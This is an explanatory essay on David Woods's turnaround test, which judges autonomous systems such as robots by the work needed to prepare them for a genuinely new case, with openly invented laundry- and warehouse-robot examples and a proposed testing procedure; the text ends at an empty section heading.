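# The turnaround test: judging an autonomous system by the work a new case requires

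## Why a successful demonstration says little about real use

The turnaround test is a way of judging an autonomous system, such as a robot or a self-driving car, by the work people must do to prepare it for its next case when that case differs by more than a change of settings. David Woods, a professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, proposed it. The test addresses a common problem in which a machine does its task in front of an audience and then fails in ordinary use. A demonstration takes place under conditions that the developers chose or prepared for, while deployment is regular use under conditions they do not control.

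*Fifty Failures a Day*, by the newsletter writer jax, describes a robot that folds ten thousand simulated towels overnight and by morning folds one more neatly than a person does. Then someone hands the physical robot a real towel, and it fails, although the task is the same and only the cloth has changed. The simulated towel was a mesh of triangles that followed simple equations. Real terry cloth bunches, clings and gets heavier when damp, so the robot's fingers close on air or grip too hard, and the towel ends up in a heap. This is an illustration, not a test report, but the difficulties it describes are ordinary.

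Woods came to the problem by studying accidents. He has worked for about forty years on safety in aviation, nuclear power and critical care medicine, and in the early 2000s he helped found resilience engineering, the study of how systems keep working when events go beyond what their designers planned for. According to *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview in the magazine Increment, the field grew out of several NASA accidents, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, for which Woods was an advising investigator.

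### Doyle's catch

Woods calls the gap between demonstration and deployment "Doyle's catch", after John Doyle, a control theorist at the California Institute of Technology. Its two halves have different histories. The first comes from *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (2010), in which Alderson and Doyle wrote that simulation and rapid prototyping (quickly building rough working versions) had become so powerful that it was "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". They made the remark in passing, before complaining that engineers are much better at deploying networked devices than at predicting how those devices will behave together.

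The second half appears in Woods's 2016 article *The Risks of Autonomy: Doyle's Catch*. Schraagen (2024) quotes the passage, which repeats the 2010 sentence and adds that the real world "is typically far from idealized", so a system needs enough robustness to close the gap between the demonstration and the real thing. Woods credits Doyle and Alderson, but the added sentence is not in their 2010 paper. It is still a fair extension, because they argue later in the paper that getting something to work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it work across all the variation in its surroundings and parts.

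In a virtual world such as the game Second Life, a building that organises people's movements needs only simple, uniform virtual materials. A physical building that does the same job also has to carry loads, shed rain and hold heat, and nearly all of its hidden complexity comes from meeting these physical demands. Similarly, an aircraft's lift, drag and propulsion are simple enough to model in a wind tunnel or on a computer, while the real complexity lies in the control systems that keep it flying in uncertain conditions.

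Alderson and Doyle do not explain why better tools should widen the gap, but that ratio suggests a reason. Simulation and prototyping reduce the work in the small fraction. They help less with the rest, because a simulator contains only the disturbances somebody wrote into it, and developers have to discover a problem like damp cloth before they can model it. Demonstrations therefore come sooner and more often, while deployment stays about as far off as before. A working demonstration is probably also weaker evidence about real use than it once was, because a team that had to build the physical machine in order to show it had already dealt with some real-world problems.

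Simulation can still be useful. Alderson and Doyle point out that Boeing relied heavily on modelling and simulation to design the 777, which by their account had flown for over a decade without a fatality when they wrote. But Boeing's engineers knew every part and connection before assembly, and they used the models to look for problems. The Internet has no complete list of parts and connections, because anyone may attach any device that follows the protocols, and the same methods apply to it only with large differences. In this respect, an autonomous machine on a public road is more like the Internet than the 777.

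Schraagen's own example is a self-driving car that encounters a pigeon. Human drivers know what to expect of pigeons and how to respond to them. A car that lacks this knowledge brakes hard, and the vehicle behind runs into it. The car detected the bird but failed to interpret it in the context of driving. A demonstration of object detection would therefore have succeeded.

### Reliability, robustness and the edge of competence

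When people discuss such failures, they loosely use several words that have distinct meanings. Suppose the makers of the towel robot have solved the problem of damp cloth, and a hotel laundry buys one of the robots and runs it for a year.

**Reliability** is the robot's record: over the year it folded, say, 99.9% of the items that reached it. Woods told Increment that reliability is "a record from the past", and that relying on it assumes a future just like the past. (Alderson and Doyle use the word more narrowly, for robustness to component failures. In the laundry that would mean folding on with a worn motor.)

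**Robustness** means keeping a stated property under a stated set of disturbances. The robot is robust to damp if it still folds neatly at every level of wetness up to some limit. Someone must have understood the disturbances beforehand. Woods's *Resilience is a Verb* ties robustness to disruptions that are "well-modeled".

The **competence envelope** is the range of situations the robot can handle as built, such as towels of certain sizes and weights, presented one at a time under certain lighting. Robustness work extends the envelope to variations the engineers thought of. Its boundaries also shift when nobody is working on them, because suppliers change and motors wear.

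Woods, in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, describes **brittleness** as a sudden collapse in performance when events challenge a system's boundaries. For example, a brittle towel-folding robot given a fitted sheet treats it as a large towel, pulls, jams its arm and stops the line, so the ordinary towels behind it go unfolded too.

**Graceful extensibility** is Woods's term for the opposite of brittleness, the capacity to stretch performance when surprise pushes a system near or beyond its limits. In a laundry with some of this capacity, the robot detects that a sheet is moving oddly, puts it aside, carries on with the towels and alerts a worker. The worker folds sheets by hand and, when there are too many, gets help from a colleague in the ironing room.

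People do most of the stretching in that last example, as Woods would expect. He told Increment that extensibility relies heavily on people and collaboration, and that no unit ever has enough of it alone. A hospital emergency room adapts to a great deal, but in a mass-casualty event it needs staff and space from the rest of the hospital. This makes a demonstration harder to interpret. If engineers stand beside the robot and quietly straighten the cloth, the audience sees what the robot and its engineers can do together, but a buyer gets only the robot.

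### How a system can be reliable and brittle at once

Woods's slides put the point in a line: "Systems can be reliable and brittle". Some simple arithmetic shows how. Let p be the share of items that fall inside the robot's envelope, a its success rate on those items, and b its success rate on everything else. Its overall record is then

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 items in the hotel are inside the envelope, and that the robot folds all of those and none of the others, for a success rate of 99.9%. In a hospital laundry where two items in five are sheets and gowns outside the envelope, the same robot's rate would fall to 60%, although nothing in it has broken. A rival robot that folds 99.9% of the familiar items and 90% of the unfamiliar ones would score 99.89% in the hotel and about 96% in the hospital. A hospital buyer who compared only the hotel scores would choose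 the first robot, even though the rival would fold far more of the hospital's laundry.

The numbers are invented, but any record from one place mixes a and b in that place's proportions. Where strange items are rare, b hardly affects the total. As jax notes, a robot with a 95% success rate fails fifty times in a thousand runs, and somebody has to go and deal with each failure. Warehouses want 99.9%, or one failure in a thousand. Going from fifty failures to one is valuable to the warehouse, but for the same reason it doesn't show how the robot would perform in the warehouse next door.

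Waymo's robotaxis were already in regular service in San Francisco when a blackout in December 2025 caused them serious trouble. Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that Phil Koopman, a safety expert and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called it a warning shot for the city's next major earthquake and proposed a full-dress rehearsal there. A company can accumulate a great deal of driving on ordinary days and still have very few hours of driving during a citywide blackout.

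Woods gives two reasons to doubt that engineers can weigh such rare events by multiplying each one's probability by the harm it would do. First, people underestimate the probabilities. By his account, Hurricane Harvey brought Houston its third "one-in-500-year" flood in three years. If that label had been right and the years independent, the chance of three in a row would have been one in 125 million, so the label was almost certainly wrong. Second, some surprises show that the model of the situation was mistaken, rather than being unlikely draws from a known distribution. He calls this model surprise. The laundry could have estimated how often a very wet towel turns up, but it had no estimate for fitted sheets because nobody had thought of them.

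### What a claim of robustness has to name

The second half of Doyle's catch holds that real use demands robustness, so it matters what "robust" means. In Alderson and Doyle's definition, a [property] of a [system] is robust if it stays unchanged under a [set of disturbances]. The square brackets mark blanks that a speaker has to fill in before the claim means anything. Alderson and Doyle also ask for a measure of invariance, since "unchanged" needs a tolerance.

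In symbols, write P(d) for the value of the property when disturbance d is present and P(0) for its value when there is none. The property is robust over a set of disturbances D, to within a tolerance e, if

|P(d) − P(0)| ≤ e for every d in D.

For the towel robot, P might be the distance between the edges of the folded towel, D might be every towel weight from 300 to 700 grams, and e might be one centimetre. An engineer can test a claim that gives these values, but not the claim that "the robot is robust", because it doesn't specify D or e. Alderson and Doyle accept such an unqualified statement only if it means that the designers have handled the system's trade-offs well.

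Under this definition, the "enough robustness" that Woods asks for to close the gap must be enough for the disturbances that deployment will bring, and nobody has a complete list of those. Developers can add to D as they learn, and each addition helps, but fitted sheets were missing from the list for the same reason that they were missing from the design. Woods therefore needs graceful extensibility as a separate idea, because robustness covers only the disturbances that somebody has named and some other capacity has to deal with the rest.

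### Why protection against one disturbance can cost protection against another

Another problem with enlarging D is that the additions can interfere with each other. Alderson and Doyle call complex systems "robust yet fragile" because the mechanisms that protect a system against some disturbances expose it to others.

In one branch of engineering this is a theorem. Bode's integral formula applies to feedback loops, in which a controller measures an error and corrects it. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, so that a value below 1 means damping and a value above 1 means amplification. In the textbook case, a linear loop that is stable before the feedback is switched on and whose response dies away fast enough at high frequencies,

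∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero upward.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where disturbances are damped and positive where they are amplified. Since the total is zero, a designer who damps disturbances at some frequencies must accept amplification at others, however the system is tuned. A robot arm tuned to resist slow changes in load will shake more when disturbed at some higher frequency.

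Elsewhere, engineers have observed the trade-off but not proved it. Backup equipment is a familiar example. Alderson and Doyle quote a textbook account of the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two flight control computers, one as a backup. Shortly after launch, the software crashed the primary computer. The system switched to the backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The faulty code was left over from the Ariane 4 and wasn't needed in that phase of the flight. Duplicate computers protect a rocket against a random hardware fault in one of them, but not against an error in software that both are running. Alderson and Doyle argue that as digital hardware has become nearly perfect, the weak point has moved into the software.

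Optimisation also makes systems brittle, but less visibly. Suppose the hotel's engineers notice that their robot spends two seconds feeling for the edge of each towel, and they remove this step because the hotel's uniform towels never require it. Output rises and the record stays at 99.9%, but the robot has lost the one behaviour that might have helped it with unfamiliar cloth. The hotel's figures don't show this loss. Woods makes the same argument about organisations. He told Increment that the pursuit of "faster, better, cheaper" inadvertently undermines the sources of resilient performance, and his slides present NASA's three failed exploration missions of 1999 and the loss of Columbia in 2003 as happening under that pressure. This is an experienced investigator's interpretation of the history, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible.

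*Autonomy and Resilience* (Woods, 2017) describes a "law of stretched systems", in which people use any new capacity until the system is again running near its limit. For example, a laundry whose robot can fold damp towels has a reason to shorten the drying cycle, which would leave the robot with damper towels to fold.

The trade-off is easy to overstate. Alderson and Doyle concede that each proven limit rests on its own special assumptions and that no single theory joins them. They also describe gratuitous fragility, which brings no benefit and which a better design can remove without sacrificing anything else. So a developer who fixes one fault has not necessarily created another.

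The usual reply to Woods is that the next generation of technology will have an envelope wide enough for the problem to fade. Woods (2015), in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, dates one version of this reply, "A little more technology will be enough, this time", to 1984. In more recent slides, Woods (2025) adds that people delegate more authority to more capable machines, so misbehaviour has larger consequences. This is a good reason to care about the edge of the envelope, but it does not show that systems will reach the edge as often as they used to. The envelope could in principle widen faster than the demands on the system grow. Finding out whether it does requires taking a system to cases its developers did not prepare for and recording what people had to do before it could handle them.

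## What the turnaround test asks and how to carry it out

In the turnaround test, that record is the main result. Woods asks how much work it takes to prepare a system for a next case that is not a simple parametric variation of the one demonstrated. A parametric variation changes the value of something already in the description of the demonstrated case, such as the weight of a towel. The test therefore measures an amount of work, whereas most tests produce a score or a verdict. Suppose two laundry robots both fail when someone hands them a fitted sheet. Engineers get one robot to fold fitted sheets after ten hours of adjustment, while the other needs a year of redevelopment. The robots would get the same result on an ordinary test because both failed, but their turnaround results would differ greatly.

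### Where the test comes from

*Resilience engineering papers*, a reading list maintained by the GitHub user lorin, includes "turnaround test" among several dozen of Woods's concepts but doesn't define it. According to lorin, Woods mentions many of these concepts in his online short course. Surfing Complexity's *Notes on David Woods's Resilience Engineering short course* (2019) describes the course as about twenty hours of lectures, so Woods may have explained the test aloud as well as in print.

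The written source is probably *The Risks of Autonomy: Doyle's Catch*, Woods's three-page commentary of 2016. The wording above is a paraphrase.

By then, Woods had been advising official bodies on autonomy for some years. According to Ohio State University, these included the Defense Science Board's Task Force on Autonomy (2012) and a National Research Council study of autonomy in civil aviation (2014). In his 2015 slides, Woods placed the advice to "put Mission, not platform, first" next to the task force's name. The turnaround test fits that advice because it concerns the next job, not the machine's specifications.

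The test seems to have had little later use. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) recommends a different test, in which assessors watch how well people and software agents coordinate when events disrupt their work, and whether they can then resume "despite lingering effects". The turnaround test instead measures the work of getting ready for a new job. There appears to be no published trial of it under that name, though a company could easily have run one without publishing it.

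### The demonstrated case, the next case, the standard and the work

Woods's question has four parts that people must pin down before they can measure anything.

The demonstrated case is a description of what the developers showed and under what conditions. For the towel robot, it might be "white hotel towels of 300 to 700 grams, one at a time, under fixed lamps, with an engineer nearby who restarts the robot after a jam". The description has to include the engineer. Woods calls automated agents "literal minded", meaning that they cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in, and says people have to repair the mismatch. If an engineer did this during the demonstration, the next site needs either an equivalent person or more development, and both are work. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) likewise argue that when people and machines share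 perception, reasoning and the choice of action, the system's design has to include a plan for how they will work together. In this test, "the system" therefore means the machine together with its working arrangements.

The next case is a particular job in a particular place, such as fitted sheets in a hospital laundry. It has to bring in something new, not just a new value for something old, and people can disagree about where that line falls. They can also disagree about which cases to pick, because no small set represents all the others. According to IDA, the "state space" of an autonomous system, which is every combination of surroundings, other actors, orders and internal condition it might meet, is too large to test exhaustively. It is also so complex and nonlinear that the usual remedy, a statistical design that picks a limited number of trials to represent the whole range, cannot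 guarantee adequate coverage. Three next cases therefore give only three observations, and it matters a great deal who chose them.

The standard is the level of performance at which the work counts as finished. Without one, the amount of work is undefined, because a team could stop when the robot folds 60% of the sheets or continue until it folds 99%, and the last few percentage points may take more work than all the others. The standard also has to reflect what the users of the new case want. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022), a proposal for certifying such systems in stages, attributes many of their "failures" to systems that work properly by a definition of success their users don't share. For example, a robot that trails a sheet across the floor and then folds it neatly would satisfy a hotel that cares about neat edges, but not a hospital that cares about hygiene.

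Turnaround work is all the human labour, data, computing and time needed to reach the standard on the new case. Some of the labour comes from people outside the development team. Laundry workers may have to sort the sheets beforehand, move the lamps and learn what a new alarm means. A table in Woods's 2015 slides compares designers' claims about autonomy with operational experience. Designers claim that automation will reduce people's work and their need for knowledge and training. According to the table, it instead creates new kinds of mental work, "often at the wrong times", places new demands on knowledge and skill, and requires more practice. Recording only the engineers' hours would miss most of this work.

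### A procedure for running the test

There is no standard procedure for the turnaround test. The one below is built from Woods's question and ideas from published work on testing autonomous systems, and nobody has tried it out as a whole.

The test begins when the developers give an independent assessor a fixed copy of the system, including its software, hardware settings, training data, operating instructions and staffing plan. Otherwise they could keep making general improvements after the demonstration, and nobody could tell which hours of work were for the new case. The assessor then runs the copy on the new case before anyone changes it. If it passes, the turnaround work is close to zero; otherwise, its score shows where the team started.

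A freeze is compatible with iterative development if each adapted version becomes the frozen version for the next round. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers developmental test and evaluation, calls for iterative approaches because the capabilities of autonomous systems keep growing.

Outsiders should choose the new cases. Woods says that AI developers overestimate the competence of their algorithms and underestimate the anomalies, exceptions and surprises of the real world. If he is right, developers who choose their own test cases will tend to pick ones they have already partly prepared for. A contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, gives some support for this. In ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, one competing team reports that most humanoid robots, including older and well-tested designs, did poorly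 and often fell when researchers did not control the test.

On the second day, the same team lost the link between its operators and its robot for at least six minutes, in a zone where it had expected full communication. The failure hurt the team in the contest, but the team wrote afterwards that it "could have easily programmed" the robot to start some behaviours by itself if the link failed. Seeing how little work the robot needed to do better would require a record of the repair, because a score sheet shows only the lost minutes.

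Outsiders might also set an unfair case, such as one that no customer would ever have or one aimed at a weakness they had heard about. To prevent this, the buyer and the developer can first agree on a general field, such as hospital laundry. People who have not seen the system then write several cases from real sites in that field and seal them before the freeze. The developer learns what a case contains only when the clock starts.

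Everyone should agree on the pass mark before anyone opens a case. Woods has collected what developers say after a failure, including "System performed as designed", "We only provided what the customer asked for" and "Our next version will be better". These replies are harder to make when the developer has already signed a definition of success.

The agreement should also limit the number of attempts. Suppose the mark is 95 successes in 100 runs, and the robot's true success rate on sheets is only 90%. If the runs are independent, it has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. A team that may repeat the whole trial ten times without improving anything has about a 45% chance of passing at least once. A robot can also fail by bad luck. One whose true rate is exactly 95% will miss the mark in about 38% of trials. More runs per trial reduce both kinds of error, except when the true rate is exactly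 at the mark. The agreement should cap the hours of effort as well. If a team has spent 3,000 hours and still hasn't passed, the assessor should record "more than 3,000 hours" and keep the case in the results, because leaving out unfinished cases would make the system look easier to adapt than it is.

The team must not make the case easier. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* describes a stage of "transitional testing", in which engineers look for the boundaries of acceptable performance and use what they learn either to change parts of the system or to restrict the contexts in which it operates. Restricting contexts is sensible in certification, where the aim is safe use. In a turnaround test, however, a laundry that gives the robot only flat sheets has replaced the case in the envelope with a different one. The assessor should record that the system did not reach the original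 case, which narrower case it did reach, and how much work that took.

From when the envelope is opened until the system passes, someone logs all the work, recording who did it, how long it took and which part of the system it involved. This includes failed attempts, meetings, contractors' work, data labelling, staff training and changes to the building. Under the certification proposal, people monitor a newly fielded system closely, then less closely as they learn how it behaves. The extra hours of supervision also count as work on the new case until supervision returns to its level in the demonstration.

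People recording the work will be tempted to leave some of it out. Woods describes three reasons organisations use to explain away the need to invest in handling breakdowns: breakdowns are rare, the record is improving, and the people involved did not follow the rules. An engineer filling in a timesheet could use any of these to justify omitting an afternoon spent on a jammed arm. A simple safeguard is to log every hour before debating how to classify it.

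Finally, the assessor reruns the original demonstration. Adapting the robot to sheets may have changed how hard it grips, so that it now drops towels. Woods's 2025 slides summarise a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, in which connections between automated systems could spread failures that would otherwise have stayed isolated. Aircraft have far more such connections than a towel robot does, but any two tasks that share a gripper or a trained model are connected in this way. If the robot now does the original task worse, the hours spent fixing it count towards the work the new case required.

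Retesting takes more work with each adaptation. After each one, the assessor should rerun the original case and every earlier new case the system has passed. That means one rerun after the first adaptation, two after the second, and n(n + 1)/2 in total after n adaptations, or 6 reruns for three new cases and 55 for ten. Each rerun also needs enough runs to detect damage. A fall from 95 successes in 100 runs to 90 in 100 could easily be chance, but a fall from 95% to 90% between two sets of 400 runs probably is not.

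### Units of turnaround work

Woods's question leaves the unit of work open. The obvious candidates each leave something out.

| Unit | What it counts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | The labour of everyone who worked on the new case | Differences in skill, and work that computers did in place of people |
| Elapsed days | The wait until the system is ready | How many people were working during the wait |
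| New training data | The examples that people collected or generated | The cost of each example, which is far higher for a real sheet than for a simulated one |
| Computing | Processor time for training and simulation | The labour of deciding what to run, and changes in the price of computing |
| Human interventions | The occasions on which a person stepped in during a run | How long each intervention took, and the attention of people who were watching and did not step in |

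Two units can rank the same pair of teams in opposite orders. Suppose two engineers adapt one robot in ten working days of eight hours, and twenty engineers adapt a rival robot in two days. The first job took 160 person-hours and the second took 320, so the pair did better on labour and the crowd did better on time. To choose between them, a buyer needs a price for delay. If an hour of engineering costs $50 and a day without the robot costs s dollars, the totals are

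8,000 + 10s for the pair, and 16,000 + 2s for the crowd.

These are equal when s is $1,000. A hospital whose laundry contractor has just gone out of business probably loses more than that each day, so it would do better with the twenty engineers. A hotel planning for next year would do better with the two.

Data and computing complicate the person-hours figure because teams can substitute them for labour. A team that used to photograph and label sheets by hand might instead generate a million simulated ones overnight. Its person-hours would fall sharply and its computing bill would rise. Someone who looked only at the hours would conclude that the robot had become easier to adapt, when the team had partly replaced labour with computing. The opposite error is to count the same work twice, by adding a price per labelled image when the log already includes the hours people spent labelling.

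Interventions are easy to count but hard to value. The DARPA contest dealt with this by setting a fixed penalty. Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session* reports that when a robot fell and could not get up, people lifted it upright and officials added ten minutes to its time. Each robot had at most an hour on the course, so a single rescue used up a sixth of the allowance. The penalty was the same whether the lift took two people or six, so it did not measure the labour involved.

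A fixed time penalty for each intervention also changes how people behave. A robot called CHIMP fell with its legs jammed in a doorway and lay there for minutes, moving a limb and then pausing for about thirty seconds before it tried again. Under the ten-minute rule, a team saves time by waiting if it expects the robot to free itself in less than ten minutes. In a warehouse where a worker could put the robot back on its feet in one minute, waiting that long would waste time. An assessor who converts interventions into time should therefore use the time they take at the actual site.

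The safest practice is to report each quantity separately, alongside any combined total and the prices used to calculate it. Readers whose wages or deadlines differ can then calculate their own totals. Person-hours are the most convenient single unit for an example if the two systems use similar amounts of data and computing.

### A worked example with two systems

As an invented example, suppose two companies each spend 2,000 person-hours building a laundry robot, and each robot folds 95 of 100 towels in its demonstration. These results give a buyer no reason to prefer either robot. With only 100 runs, each robot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. An outside panel then sets the same three new cases for both robots, in the same order, and both companies bring their robots up to the agreed standard each time.

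To compare a new case with the original effort, divide its hours by the hours of the first build:

turnaround share = hours for the new case ÷ hours for the first build.

| | System A, hours | System A, share | System B, hours | System B, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First build | 2,000 | 100% | 2,000 | 100% |
| New case 1 | 1,200 | 60% | 400 | 20% |
| New case 2 | 1,100 | 55% | 150 | 7.5% |
| New case 3 | 1,150 | 57.5% | 60 | 3% |
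| All three new cases | 3,450 | 172.5% | 610 | 30.5% |

System A needs more than half the hours of a first build for every new case. Its hours fall slightly and then rise slightly, so work on one case doesn't appear to reduce the work on the next. Each sale of A effectively starts a new project. System B takes fewer hours from the start, and each case takes about two-fifths of the hours of the one before. By the third case, A needs 19 times as many hours as B.

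The number of hours B needed is better established than the downward trend in those hours, which rests on three cases in a single order. If the panel happened to put the hardest case first and the easiest last, B's hours could have fallen without any accumulated benefit. A's results are a partial check, since A was tested on the same cases in the same order and its hours stayed flat, but a case can be easy for one design and hard for another. A stronger check would be to give frozen copies of B to several separate teams and have each team take the cases in a different order. A single team wouldn't work, because engineers remember what they learned on the last case even after they restore the old software.

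Now suppose the assessor reruns the towel demonstration after B's third adaptation and finds that the robot now drops towels. Its developers spend another 90 hours on repairs. The third case then takes 60 + 90 = 150 hours, or 7.5% of the first build, and B's shares for the three cases become 20%, 7.5% and 7.5%. Its total rises from 610 to 700 hours, or 35% of the first build.

B still takes only about a fifth of A's total hours, but its hours no longer fall with every case, which matters most for planning. A manager who saw the figures without the repair, and assumed that each case would keep taking two-fifths of the hours of the last, would plan 24 hours for a fourth case. With the repair included, 150 hours is a more sensible guess. The developers could have honestly reached the lower figure by booking the 90 hours as routine maintenance of the towel robot, so the procedure has to assign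 repairs to a case in advance. If nobody had rerun the demonstration, the damage would first have been noticed in a customer's laundry.

The shares can also mislead, because a first build that takes many hours makes the work on every later case look small. Suppose B had taken 4,000 hours to build and everything else, including the repair, had stayed the same. Its shares would halve to 10%, 3.75% and 3.75%, although its developers would do as much work at each new site. Raw hours should therefore always accompany the percentages.

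The larger first build might still be worthwhile. Woods argues that responding to surprise requires "preparatory investments", and developers who make them, for instance by writing tools for teaching the robot a new fabric quickly, will tend to need more hours at the start and fewer later. Counting the first build, A takes a total of 3,200 hours after one new case, 4,300 after two and 5,450 after three. The version of B with the larger first build takes 4,400, 4,550 and 4,700. A company with one or two new sites would therefore spend fewer hours on A, while a company with three would spend fewer on B.

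## When a new case is more than a change of settings

The comparison of systems A and B assumed that the panel's three cases were more than parametric variations. If the panel had just chosen slightly heavier towels each time, the few hours of work B needed would have shown only that the robot could handle small increases in weight. An assessor therefore needs a definition of parametric variation that would lead a developer and a buyer to classify the same case the same way.

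Reliability engineers have a usable way to distinguish a change of settings from a larger change. In *System resiliency quantification using non-state-space and state-space analytic models*, Ghosh, Kim and Trivedi (2013) call a change parametric if it raises or lowers the value of an input to their mathematical model of a system, such as how often a part fails. They call it structural if it adds or removes a state or a transition between states, or alters how the parts are configured. Whether a change is parametric or structural therefore depends on the model, which must be written down first. For the turnaround test, that model is a description of the demonstrated case.

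### Describing the demonstrated case

Consider a warehouse robot that lifts cardboard boxes off a table and stacks them on a pallet. Before the demonstration, the developers and the buyer sign this description:

| Part of the description | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mass of the box | 1 to 10 kg |
| Longest side | 20 to 60 cm |
| Light at the table | 200 to 800 lux |
| Position of the box | Anywhere on the table |
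| Relations | The box lies still until the robot grips it, and nothing else moves within reach |
| Goal | As many boxes an hour as possible, with at most 1 drop in 1,000 |

Write xᵢ for the value of each factor, and aᵢ and bᵢ for the ends of its range. The description covers every combination in which

aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for all i,

as long as the relations and the goal stay as written. A parametric variation changes one or more of the values xᵢ and nothing else. A structural change adds a factor, a relation or a goal.

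A new case can differ from the demonstration in four ways, ordered here from smallest to largest. It can have a new value inside a tested range, such as a 7 kg box when the demonstration used boxes of 2, 5 and 10 kg. It can have a value outside the range, such as 14 kg. It can involve a factor that isn't on the list, such as how slippery the box is. Or it can involve a new relation between factors, or a new goal.

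The turnaround test measures the work that new factors, relations and goals require. A new value inside the range that the developers already claimed the system could handle only checks that claim. If a robot drops a 7 kg box that falls within that range, the hours of repair count as part of the first build.

A value outside the range is a borderline case. It is parametric by definition, since mass was on the list. But parametric variations are set aside because developers can handle them by adjusting what they already have, and that may not be true beyond the range. An arm whose motors can lift at most 12 kg won't lift 14 kg at any setting, so somebody has to change the machine. Ghosh and colleagues likewise count parametric changes among the shocks that test a system's resilience, provided they go beyond what the designers considered.

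Other quantities have no such sharp threshold for failure. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) tested five image-recognition networks, without retraining them, on a thousand photographs degraded in ten ways, including darkening and blurring, and at ten strengths. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, although some kinds of damage reduced it quickly. However, those networks are now old, and classification accuracy can fall gradually, whereas an attempt to move a box off a table either succeeds or fails.

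An assessor can't tell beforehand whether an out-of-range value will need an adjustment or a redesign, so it is safest to report these cases in a separate column. Calling a case structural only after it turns out to need a lot of work would fill the test with hard cases and make every system look brittle.

### Five changes to the warehouse robot's job

| Change | What it does to the description | Step |
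|---|---|---|
| A heavier box, 14 kg | Moves mass past 10 kg | Value outside the range |
| Much dimmer light, 20 lux | Moves light below 200 lux | Value outside the range |
| A transparent bag | Adds transparency and softness | New factor |
| A person who hands over the box | Makes the position of the box depend on a person and on the arm | New relation |
| An order to protect fragile goods at the cost of speed | Replaces the measure of success | New goal |

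*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) provides an outside check on these placements. It starts from a base task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and sorts changes to that task by whether they alter the camera image, the wording of the instruction or the movements an expert would make. It then divides these classes and their combinations into 22 narrower categories.

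Dimmer light changes only the image, because an expert would still move the arm in the same way. A heavier box looks the same in the image but requires different movements. The two cases are therefore likely to need different work, such as a lamp or a better camera for the dim light and a firmer grip or a stronger arm for the heavy box.

The transparent bag looks different, has a different name and sags in the gripper, so if the robot fails, the assessor won't know whether transparency or softness caused the failure. Gao and colleagues concentrate on single changes, and an assessor could do the same by also testing a clear rigid box and an opaque bag.

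When a person hands the robot the box, the box's position starts to depend on how the robot moves, because people pull back from an arm that comes at them too fast. *NovGrid* (2022), a simple simulated world for testing how software agents respond to change, similarly separates an object's own properties, such as mass or shape, from its relationships with other things. None of the 22 headings in Gao and colleagues' taxonomy clearly covers somebody else moving the object during the task, although one deals with how people use objects. They say they derived the headings empirically and that later work may add more. Even specialists listing the factors in robot handling can miss one that matters in a warehouse.

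The order to protect fragile goods needs some arithmetic. Suppose that with a load of glassware the robot can work fast, moving 300 boxes an hour and cracking the contents of 3, or slowly, moving 200 and cracking 1 every five hours. If each box moved earns $1 and each breakage costs w dollars, the hourly results are

300 − 3w for fast work, and 200 − 0.2w for slow work.

Slow work is better once a breakage costs more than about $36. Under the old goal, the developers had no reason to give the robot a slow mode, and they may have tuned its grip, speed and route for fast work.

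Researchers disagree about how to classify a change of goal. *NovGrid* leaves such changes out and treats them as closer to learning several tasks. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) groups the measure of performance with the ranges from which a simulator draws its starting values, and separates both from changes to how the world works. That grouping suits a simulator, because neither goals nor starting positions affect the physics. In a turnaround test, a new goal fits better with new factors, because it can invalidate choices that developers made throughout the system.

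A change of settings can sharply reduce a system's reliability, and so can a change to its structure. Ghosh and colleagues modelled a nuclear reactor's emergency cooling system over three phases of ten hours. In one calculation they cut a single component's mean time to failure from 1,000 hours to 50 during the middle phase, which raises its chance of failing in those ten hours from about 1% to about 18%. In another they changed which combinations of failures would bring the system down. Calculated reliability dropped sharply both times, although only the second change was structural.

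### Randomised simulation and broad pre-training

Developers can widen the ranges without handling more real boxes by training the robot in a simulator that draws new values for every run, a method called domain randomisation. In one world that Molineaux and colleagues describe, rovers cross a six-by-six grid in which each square has a 30% chance of being muddy, and mud cuts their speed to about half, with some variation between runs. A rover that trains on thousands of these grids meets mud in many arrangements but never meets ice. In their formal language, the scenario generator may assign values only to properties that the description of the world already contains.

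The warehouse developers could sample masses from 0.5 to 20 kg and light levels from 10 to 2,000 lux in the simulator. These ranges would cover the 14 kg box and the 20 lux table, but they would add no new factors, so the clear bag would still be missing. Wide ranges might help a little with unlisted factors. A robot that has learned to tighten its grip whenever a load slips could do the same with a damp box, even if the simulator didn't include dampness, but the developers couldn't count on this without trying a damp box.

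In broad pre-training, a robot model first trains on large collections of images, text and recordings of other robots, which vary in ways that its developers never listed. Gao and colleagues compared a model trained on one collection of robot recordings with a version trained on a much larger mixture covering many kinds of robot. The larger mixture raised average success from 22% to 48% on changes that affected both the image and the required movements. However, it did not significantly improve the first model's weakest areas, which were new camera angles, objects of a different size or shape, and instructions that identify an object by its position relative to others.

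In a separate trial, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device coped with instructions translated into a new language, while two other models failed almost entirely. So pre-training does seem to add factors to the list, but unevenly. Newer models may well cover more factors, but developers can find out which ones only by testing for them.

### The objection that any change can become parametric

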